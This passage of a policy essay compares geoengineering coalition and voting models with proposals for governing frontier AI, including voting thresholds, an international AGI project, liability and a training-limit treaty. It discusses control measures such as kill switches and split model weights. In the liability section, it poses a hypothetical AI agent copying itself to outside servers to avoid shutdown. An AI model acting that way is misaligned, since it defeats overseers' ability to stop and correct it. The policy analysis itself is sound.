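The effect of the threat also depends on the estimate of harm, which is low. A temperature one degree from the ideal costs an economy the size of the United States about 9 billion dollars a year, or 0.05% of its output. If the harm were ten times greater, the threat would help much more. Joint deployment would then occur at gaps from about 0.2 to 2.1 °C, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 °C if no state could warm the climate.

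The model also rules out payments between countries. In the first example, the keen country could pay 3 billion dollars of the reluctant one's share of the cost. Both would then be better off than under free driving, even without the threat. If governments can negotiate how to split the cost, developing a warming technology as a deterrent seems an expensive way to get the same result.

Heyen and colleagues also modelled a group of seven countries, one keen and six moderate. When warming was possible, the keen country was willing to join a coalition with some of the others over a much wider range of disagreement. It was less interested in a coalition of all seven, where its preferences would have only a seventh of the weight. This result is some of the best support in the models for keeping the group small.

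People may handle a clash worse than the theory predicts. Abatayo and colleagues (2020) ran a laboratory game in which teams could add to or subtract from the total, as Heyen and Tavoni describe. On average, the teams worked against each other as the theory predicts, but in many rounds the total was far too high or too low. Groups of six lost more than pairs.

### Majorities that shut out the free driver

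*Solar geoengineering governance* (Heyen and Lehtomaa, 2021) models far-sighted countries, which consider, before leaving a coalition, whether others will leave too and which coalition will form next. These countries restrain the free driver without warming the planet or paying anyone, because only a majority may deploy solar geoengineering.

Suppose C, D and E are the capable states, at least two of them must agree before anyone deploys, and any coalition adopts the average of its members' ideal levels. A coalition of all three cools by 0.97 °C, and D loses 0.125 a year. If C and D leave, E cannot deploy alone, so cooling stops and D's annual loss rises to 0.2. Once C and D form a new coalition, which cools by 0.7 °C, D's annual loss falls to 0.025. D would therefore stay with E if it considered only the coming year, but would leave if it looked further ahead.

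Heyen and Tavoni explain that under weak governance, where any country may deploy as it likes, the same model ends in free driving. The restraint therefore comes from the majority rule, which E would ignore unless C and D could stop E by force or sanctions.

Ricke and colleagues (2013) find that once a coalition is powerful enough to deploy, it gains by excluding other countries, because each new member makes the compromise less attractive to existing members. This makes it less likely that a small group would later admit more states, as Lloyd and Oppenheimer hope, unless its founding treaty requires it to.

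Researchers also disagree about what makes agreements last. In Heyen and colleagues' model, the gap between countries' ideal levels determines whether they do. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* finds that countries' preferences do not affect stability, but that the most stable agreements become less stable when countries think the technology is riskier. If that is right, an alarming research result could break up an agreement even if its members still wanted similar temperatures.

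### Which small groups would do well?

Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, simulate small coalitions in a model of 155 countries. Each coalition has at most four members from among the largest economies and populations, including at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil, the only countries they assume could develop the technology independently. There are 438,204 such coalitions, and the preliminary results cover 1,833 scenarios drawn from a representative sample.

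The main measure, the loss of world economic output in 2100, depends chiefly on which major powers belong to the coalition and on the average latitude of its members' populations. If a coalition can inject particles at any latitude, coalitions centred between the equator and 15° north consistently do best. They keep economic losses no higher than in a world that limits warming to 1.5 °C without geoengineering. Coalitions with more than one major power also tend to do better than the alternatives, except those that include both the United States and China.

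That exception is a problem for a pact based only on power, since these two would be its obvious members and both lie well north of the best-performing band. Adding India or Brazil might produce a better climate for the rest of the world, much as adding C to the pact between D and E does.

Andreoni and colleagues have not yet reported which coalitions would last. They plan to test whether members would leave, both when one departure ends the coalition and when the others can continue. A major power could leave and deploy alone, whereas a smaller member that left would lose access to the technology. Resources' *Addressing social science questions about solar radiation modification* suggests that small groups may be more stable because they can more easily reinforce shared norms, which is plausible, although a free driver has strong reasons to break such norms.

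### Countries without a vote

The pact between D and E leaves most of the remaining harm with countries that have no say in it. At 0.8 °C, A, B and C together lose 0.9 out of a total loss of 1.075. A loses 0.45, nine times as much as it would with no cooling, and B loses three times as much as it would with no cooling. These countries are still much better off than under free driving, but D and E would have chosen the level that harms them.

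Excluding states raises practical problems as well as questions of fairness, because outsiders may refuse overflights, impose sanctions or support a rival programme. Lloyd and Oppenheimer accept that a small group is more effective but somewhat less legitimate, and they mainly propose rotating seats to address this.

The effect of those seats on the level of cooling would depend on the voting rule. Suppose A, B and C take turns in a third seat beside D and E, with equal votes under Weitzman's rule. Each member can then force a decrease, so the group cools by 0.2 °C in A's term, 0.4 °C in B's and 0.6 °C in C's. All three levels are better for the world than 0.8 °C, but the planet would warm or cool each time the third member changed.

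If every member has a veto instead, the level can only rise. The group agrees on 0.2 °C in A's term, then raises the level to 0.4 °C in B's and 0.6 °C in C's. When A returns, D and E veto any decrease. Giving the outsiders one permanent seat with a shared vote would avoid both problems, although they would first have to agree on how to use that vote.

Some hot, poor countries outside the agreement may want more cooling than the capable states do, and a seat with a veto would not help them get it.

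### A share for every country

In *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, Andrew Lockley (2019) proposed a scheme in which no bloc of states would decide for the others. Countries would first agree on the most cooling that anyone could realistically want, such as a return to the pre-industrial temperature. Each would then receive a fixed share of that total, which it could deploy or leave unused. Lockley suggested dividing the shares according to historical emissions, with population as one alternative. He compared the scheme to an overheated train carriage in which the passengers control the windows.

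If the maximum is 1.5 °C and the five countries have equal shares, each may cool by 0.3 °C. D and E use their full shares, which brings the total to 0.6 °C. That is exactly what C wants and more than A and B want, so nobody adds more. The summed loss is 0.725, the same as under a pact among C, D and E, but without a vote or a payment.

The outcome depends on the size of the shares. With a maximum of 2 °C, D and E could reach 0.8 °C by themselves. Shares based on historical emissions would be small for hot countries that have emitted little and large for old industrial powers. If E were one of those powers and held half of the 1.5 °C, it would cool by 0.75 °C and D would add 0.05 °C, again reaching 0.8 °C.

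Every country has a right to act under this scheme, which makes it fairer than a pact between two powers. But A can use its share only to add cooling, so it would have to pay D or E to do less. The scheme also fails the joining test, because E loses 0.225 by keeping to its share and nothing in the scheme makes it do so. A pact among capable states at least includes a state with the means and motive to hold E to its promise.

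### Research rules as a first step

Parson and Ernst hoped that research would produce shared norms before governments had to decide about deployment. In February 2026 a group of scientific, policy and civil society organisations announced a platform for governing solar geoengineering research, according to AGU (2026), a scientific society. SolarQuarter's *Global coalition launches solar geoengineering research governance platform to strengthen transparency* (2026) reports that the partners planned to draft a charter together and launch the platform in July.

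The platform's founders are organisations, so its charter would not bind governments, but it could still influence Britain's. The country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the largest public funder of research in this field, intends to be the first institution to adopt the platform's principles. A public funder can require grant recipients to be open about their experiments and results. If agencies in the United States and China adopted the same requirement, each government would know more about what the other could do, which would make a later agreement easier to monitor.

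## Voting rules proposed for deploying frontier AI

Only a few states could cool the planet alone, and only a few companies and governments can build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. In both cases, one actor's decision could affect everyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) provides the argument that connects the two fields.

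Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty nations that can each cool the Earth with sulfate particles. All twenty want what is best for the world and differ only in their estimates of the effects. Nineteen conclude that the particles would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. The more nations there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic enough to act when it shouldn't, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

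### Five developers and one release

Suppose five developers can each release an AI model that would do more harm than good. All of them care only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the model beneficial, and their errors are independent. If any one of them may release it, the chance of a release is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With twenty developers, the chance is 88%. If three of the five have to agree, it falls to

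10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

A good rule must also let beneficial models through. Suppose each developer recognises a beneficial model 90% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of releasing a beneficial model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
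| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Unanimity would block about four in ten beneficial models. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Their example is the UN Security Council veto, though they add that some vetoes reflect national interests more than different estimates of the common good.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to release a harmful model than to block a beneficial one. If harmful and beneficial models are equally common, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile only if releasing a harmful model is more than nine times as bad. Requiring all five instead of four is worthwhile only if it is more than 729 times as bad. Weitzman's three-to-one weighting, which led him to a three-quarters threshold, would justify only a simple majority here. The thresholds differ because his voters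 report their preferences, while these voters report their beliefs about the model, and three independent approvals out of five are already good evidence.

A higher threshold is easier to justify if most proposed releases are harmful. If more than nine in ten are harmful, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three, even when wrongly approving a release is no worse than wrongly blocking one.

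All these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic for AI because developers use similar training methods and may rely on the same safety tests. If there is a 5% chance that a flawed test misleads all five, a harmful model has at least a 5% chance of release even if all five must approve it. Commissioning a second, different test might do more good than raising the threshold.

### Restraint without a vote

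A developer could also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. The idea comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value, so a careful bidder offers less than its own estimate. Similarly, a developer could ask how good a release would be if every other developer had considered it and decided against it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of possible actions, and the errors in estimating them, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. Following these thresholds requires no treaty or communication, but it works best if everyone does it, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can make such calculations reliably.

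Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that unilateral action has often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, and a vote among people with access to them would probably have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have favoured the leak.

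Deciding who should vote is also hard. A vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, so it favours enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether to admit a nation that wants to vote on geoengineering but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding it because, unlike the other voters, it would not give up any freedom to act. In the five-country example, however, E is the only country that needs restraining, so a vote that excluded it would serve no purpose.

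### Different judgements or different interests

The unilateralist's curse is easier to remedy than free driving. Developers with the same goal can compare evidence and may then agree. If they still disagree, each has a reason to accept a vote, because it expects the group to make fewer mistakes than the most optimistic member. In the geoengineering example, E wants 1.5 °C of cooling even when everyone agrees on the facts, and it loses 0.275 by accepting the vote.

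Decisions about AI involve both misjudged risks and conflicting interests. A company may misjudge a model's risks, but it also earns money from releasing the model, while other people bear much of any harm. A government may want military advantage. Better evidence would correct the misjudgement but would not remove the profit or military motive.

AI companies also face competitive pressure, which both models leave out. The planet cools by the same amount whichever country sprays the particles, but a company that holds back an AI system may lose customers to a rival that does not. Two companies could therefore each release a system even if both would prefer that nobody did. Neither would gain by holding back alone, but a vote that binds both could help them.

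Shared goals do not guarantee honest votes either. Under unanimity, a doubtful developer's vote matters only if the other four approve. With the error rates above, four approvals and one doubt make the model 729 times as likely to be beneficial as harmful. The doubter should therefore vote in favour unless a harmful release would be extraordinarily bad. If every doubter reasons this way, unanimity no longer protects against harmful releases. A simple majority avoids this problem because a developer's vote matters only if the other four split two to two, and those votes cancel out.

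### A project in which the United States holds 52%

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a detailed voting proposal for AI in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

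Several democracies would develop AGI together, contracting the work to companies, and would ban frontier training outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips.

Members would vote according to their equity, or ownership shares, in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

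Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values it should follow would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. (A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.)

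### Which shares carry votes?

Only countries would vote. If a country buys part of the 23%, it gets votes, but if a company buys it, those votes disappear and everyone else's share rises. It is less clear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The draft treaty gives votes in proportion to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can be in good standing without joining. The American share therefore depends on who buys and how governments interpret the text:

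| Who buys the 23% | US share if the reserved 10% votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies and individuals only | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the first case, the United States and the eight other founders together have 67% of the votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority. If any founder with more than a third of a percent of the votes refuses, the United States needs votes from outside the group. If companies buy the whole 23%, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes and passes the two-thirds threshold alone.

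The only real constraint is then that six of the nine founders must agree. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a deployment. Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand, which together have about 1% of the world's people, could do so.

The project might also begin in this position, because nobody would yet have bought the equity for sale. To bring the United States below two thirds of the votes, other countries would have to buy just over one percentage point of the equity if the reserved 10% carries votes, or just over eleven if it does not.

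However, the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could then deploy a model alone if companies bought all the equity on offer. This is probably an oversight, since the main text describes meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions, but leaving it in a real treaty would be a serious mistake.

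Countries outside the founding group have much less protection. The founding countries have about 9% of the world's population but hold 67% of the equity, so they can pass any major decision if they all agree. China's share of the reserved equity would be slightly under 1%, too little for a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment. China could buy more, but even buying the whole 23% would leave it short of the third it would need to block a decision.

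MacAskill acknowledges that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world. A companion Forethought note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, also favors fixed voting power over one vote per person or per country. The note suggests that the first AGI project might evolve into a world government, which is a strong reason to worry about who holds the votes at the start.

### What Intelsat's members accepted

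MacAskill took the design from Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar had described its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with about 60% of the votes, based on its expected use of the system, and a cap on votes for new members kept its share above half.

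The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required more than the American votes for fourteen kinds of decision. The supporters' combined vote had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so in practice the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, after sixty days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

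The United States gave up much of this power in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, capped any member at 40% of the votes on the board. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block a decision under the second rule.

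Intelsat shows that a superpower can accept a binding vote that it might lose, but the American armed forces had their own satellites, so losing a vote on Intelsat's board would not have threatened national security. The United States had also promised from the start to renegotiate, in exchange for quick and favourable interim terms. MacAskill proposes a similar bargain, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

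That promise may be harder to keep for AI. In the 1960s, people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A country with AGI might instead extend its lead and have less reason to share power five years later. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may refuse to give up long-term influence if it expects to become more dominant.

Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, and its members made most decisions unanimously under the interim agreement. This is a good record, but it is little evidence of how members would have handled losing an important vote.

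Intelsat also had weak rules on competition. Members that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about significant economic harm, but its assembly could only make recommendations. The United States later approved private rivals. In an order JAXA reproduces, the country's communications regulator granted three applications, subject to such consultations. Intelsat had cleared earlier systems case by case, without defining how much harm was too much.

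Members privatised Intelsat in 2001. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to supervise the company's public obligations. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation has at times lacked necessary funding. An AGI treaty that relied on a similar supervisor would need funding that the company it supervised could not cut off.

### Would the AGI project pass the four tests?

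The proposal gives members fairly good incentives to vote honestly. When they vote yes or no on a deployment, none can gain by voting against what it wants unless it makes a side deal. The United States could easily make such deals, for example by offering chips to a founder whose approval it needs. Choosing a model's values is more complicated because members would have many options, and some might vote tactically for a compromise.

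Joining is harder, but the United States has more reason to sign than E does. E gets all the cooling it wants outside a treaty, while an American AGI project would still depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and on foreign researchers and customers. MacAskill suggests that other founders could form a coalition first, offer to share costs and secure the chip supply, and threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets if the United States refused.

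These threats would be expensive to carry out, and some governments rely on American military protection. MacAskill admits many of the threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would take greater risks if they believed AGI was close. He also argues that weak threats may be enough because the plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions. This is plausible, but it means the version easiest for the United States to join would restrain it least.

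China's participation is more doubtful. It would have to stop frontier training, and in return it would get limited access to the project's models, trade in AI products and a small share of profits. If it stayed outside and kept training frontier models, the project would lose the monopoly that is meant to let it slow down safely.

The other members could not vote to punish the United States for breaking the treaty. The draft treaty makes enforcement a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members can never have more than 48%. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries, leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the founders would split the encrypted model weights among themselves.

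The key to the weights could be split using Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a random curve and gives each founder one point on it. If the curve is a polynomial of degree five, six points are enough to reconstruct the key, but five reveal nothing about it. Six of the nine founders would therefore have to cooperate before anyone could use the model.

This would enforce the first vote well but would be weaker afterwards, because the data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a government that controls the building might then copy them. Special hardware could make copying harder, but the other founders would have to trust whoever made and installed it.

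MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade and wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If members paid a trillion dollars in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe $520 billion and the other eight founders an average of about $19 billion each. If countries in good standing received their 10% free, the paying investors would also have to cover that share. By comparison, Intelsat's founders planned to share costs of only $200 million.

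Governments would receive profits in return, so the scheme could pass the funding test if they expected AGI to be very lucrative. Governments that doubted this would face a huge bill for a speculative investment. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and says he has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may solve more of the safety problem than he had thought.

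### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people, funds and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. The model would not need a new international organisation.

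As an illustration, Bostrom describes classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Such a system could give some shareholders far more control than their ownership stake. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the strongest class, and everyone else held shares in the weakest, the founders would cast 91% of the votes.

The main argument for this model is that powerful people would accept it. Company leaders would keep their positions, governments would not have to provide a trillion dollars, and foreign rivals could gain from American success. The comparison of proposals in *open global investment comparisons and critique* puts the setup time at months for this model and years for an Intelsat for AGI.

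Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. A project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any would score about 0.96. The advantage is modest and concerns ownership more than control, since share classes with different voting rights could concentrate the votes.

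Deploying a model would take a company that wants to deploy it and a government that allows it, not a general vote, so each would have a veto. Suppose the company and the government are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. A harmful model then gets through 1% of the time and a beneficial one 81%. With five competing companies, the figures rise to 4.1% and 90%, because the government has to judge whatever the most optimistic company proposes. Both figures are worse than under a three-in-five vote.

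This model does better than the treaty on the joining and funding tests, but it does less to restrain the host government, which could break its promises once AGI became important to national security. The critique raises this problem and notes that China limits foreign investment and exerts significant control over its companies. Bostrom replies that investors still trust American financial commitments, and suggests placing data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

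The writer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that society does not currently tax people for increasing this risk and that punishing them retroactively might be wrong, though the model would allow higher taxes on very large gains. His reply addresses fairness to people who have already invested but does not remove the incentive to take more risks in future.

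### Which deployments can a vote reverse?

Weitzman wanted it to be hard to increase cooling and easy to reduce it. Neither MacAskill nor Bostrom applies this idea to AI, but their proposals contain parts of it. MacAskill would require broad agreement to deploy a model, and the kill switches would provide a quick way to stop one.

MacAskill's draft treaty lists when to deploy a model as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. If withdrawal is an ordinary decision, the United States alone can order or prevent it. If it counts as a deployment decision, it needs two thirds of the votes and the support of six founders, so withdrawing a model is as hard as deploying it.

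The kill switches could correct this, but their reliability depends on how many founders must agree to use them. Suppose any founder can shut down the data centres alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it necessary. With nine founders, the chance of a needless shutdown is then 61%. Requiring four founders to agree reduces this to 0.8%, and a necessary shutdown would still almost always happen if each founder recognises a real emergency 90% of the time. Four founders are also enough to block a deployment, so the same minority could prevent a model's use or end it.

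Bostrom describes a technical system that could enforce such a rule. Each participating country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of six messages, any four countries could stop them by withholding their messages. In Bostrom's example, stopping takes two thirds of the countries, but the system there is meant to protect investors from seizure, and the host government can still block unsafe products.

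MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. In a forum copy of his proposal, Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he suggests a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned the half of the computing power located there, that half would survive even if all eight other founders destroyed their chips. Destroying them would slow a country that broke the agreement but might not stop it.

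Switching off a model overnight could also be dangerous if hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on it, much as stopping solar geoengineering would bring back the warming it had masked. The treaty could let four founders halt new deployments immediately and phase out existing services over a longer period, except in an emergency.

These voting rules work only while the project controls every copy of the model. Stratospheric particles fall out within about two years, but no vote can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded or stolen them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to prevent well-resourced attackers from stealing weights.

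Releasing weights should therefore need more support than offering a model through the project's own computers. Under a three-in-five rule, a harmful hosted model has a 0.86% chance of approval. If members vote again after seeing how it behaves, and their errors in the two votes are independent, the chance that they approve it both times is less than 0.01%. Members vote only once on releasing weights. MacAskill's proposal sets the same threshold for hosting and release, but a treaty could require a period of hosted use before the vote on release, and require seven or eight founders, instead of six, to approve it.

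## Liability and great-power agreements for frontier AI

Two other remedies for free driving have counterparts in AI policy. Courts could make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, and the few governments able to build frontier AI, or to stop others from building it, could make binding agreements with one another.

Either remedy would have to work against the fear of losing to rivals, a motive that E, the eager country, does not have. Frontier AI costs billions of dollars, and its gains go largely to the builder. A developer may press ahead out of this fear, as well as because it is more optimistic than its rivals.

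### The price of falling behind

Suppose two builders, either companies or governments, each earn 10 if both hold back or both race. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 2. Each racer also creates a danger that costs each builder 2 on average, and the rest of the world much more.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Builder races | 14 | 6 |

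Each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 6, although both would prefer 10. Paying one side to stop would achieve little, because it would want at least 6 and its rival would keep racing.

A rule that binds both builders needs no payment, because each gains 4 from it. The joining test is therefore easier to pass than with E, who always does better outside the agreement. Compliance is harder, because each builder can gain 4 by racing in secret while the other complies.

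An agreement is also harder to reach if one builder is ahead. Suppose the leader would earn 16 in a race and the laggard 4. After subtracting the danger, the leader expects 12 from racing and would lose 2 by agreeing to hold back. It won't accept any vote or treaty unless it is compensated for that loss. The laggard gains 10 from the agreement, so it could afford to pay. But if each side believes it is ahead, both will want payment and neither will offer it.

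### Making developers pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. He argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of advanced AI, while people who had no say bear most of the risk. In a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised, he proposed strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's actual loss). His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

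Strict liability suits AI better than solar geoengineering for two reasons. First, it makes E stop cooling too early because E cannot charge the countries that benefit, whereas an AI developer can charge its customers and so would give up fewer useful systems. Second, a company is subject to its own country's courts, while the United States and China can refuse the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

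In the race example, both builders would hold back if each expected to owe more than 6 for racing. If only one faced that liability, it would hold back and its rival would gain 14. Weil acknowledges this problem in *The limits of liability* (2024), noting that developers might move to countries with weaker laws and that victims might struggle to collect from a foreign company with few local assets. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

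A more basic limit is that nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion. A developer worth $500 billion would go bankrupt long before covering the damage. Its expected payment is only $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers will be in this position and notes that many experts think a major AI catastrophe could come soon. In the worst case, no victims or courts would survive to hold the developer liable.

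### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes collecting the missing money from smaller accidents. If an AI agent copied itself to outside servers to avoid being shut down, and did $100 million of damage before engineers stopped it, a court would award the $100 million plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same behaviour might have caused.

In the example, the developer escapes $9.5 billion of the expected harm. The punitive damages needed to restore its incentive depend on how likely a near miss is:

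| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $19 billion |
| 1 in 20 | $190 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $950 billion |

The last sum is more than the developer is worth. Weil accepts that the scheme would not work for catastrophes likely to come without warning. Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger, so courts would have to award the highest damages where the same precautions reduce both risks.

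In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout calls the idea an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate the constitutional right to due process, and doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers more careful. Both objections seem strong. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and $19 billion is 190 times the $100 million in compensation. The award also depends on a probability that no jury could estimate well. If jurors put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award falls from $19 billion to $1.9 billion.

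### Insurance on the nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the rules for nuclear power to frontier AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, but only up to a limit. It would have to carry insurance for that amount, so victims could collect even if it went bankrupt. Insurers would then have a reason to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter regulation.

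American nuclear operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to about $16 billion in total. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost roughly ten times that. Insurance on the nuclear model can therefore cover a serious accident but not the worst ones.

For larger losses, Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort and have it charge developers according to their risk. In the example, a fee of $9.5 billion would give the developer the right incentive before any accident happened. Such a fee is simpler than punitive damages and would work even for catastrophes that come without warning. Officials would have to estimate the same uncertain probability that a jury would, though they could employ experts and revise the fee every year.

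Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper powers, a view that Weil disputes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil may well be right about ordinary harms, because a developer knows more than a regulator about how to make its product safer. But his critics have the stronger argument about catastrophes, largely because of limits Weil himself describes. He adds that liability does little to restrain governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and whose officials respond more to politics than to money.

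### Was the AI to blame?

Harm from AI may be easier to trace to its cause than a drought under solar geoengineering. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the company running it will often have a record of what it did. The dispute is more likely to be about who should pay: the developer, the business that deployed the agent or the person who instructed it.

Records may be missing if the attacker downloaded a model and ran it privately. If a criminal used AI only for advice, a court would have to ask whether the crime would have succeeded anyway. The court can't rerun the crime without the AI, as climate scientists can rerun their models without the particles. The nearest substitute is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

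Some chains of cause and effect are too long for any court to assign liability. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model and so helps slower rivals catch up. The leading companies may then hurry and take less care, but it would be neither fair nor practical to hold the company that published the details liable for any harm that results.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no federal liability law for frontier AI. Victims rely mainly on state law and usually have to prove carelessness. Strict liability applies to some defective products, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed. California no longer lets defendants argue as a defense that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Its frontier AI safety law, in force since January 2026, has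 penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's attorney general can seek them.

Members of Congress have proposed much more, but none of their bills is law yet. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Democrats won both houses in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

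The European Union is further ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove carelessness, and courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But businesses cannot claim compensation under the directive, and in most countries a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. That defence could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because developers are often surprised by what it does. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, but the fines do not go to victims.

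### A limit on training, led by two governments

An agreement among a few states would try to prevent a catastrophe directly, so no one would need to value one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

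The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for some leading models of 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

The draft would give governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could build more capable models while staying under the same thresholds.

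### Who could change the limit?

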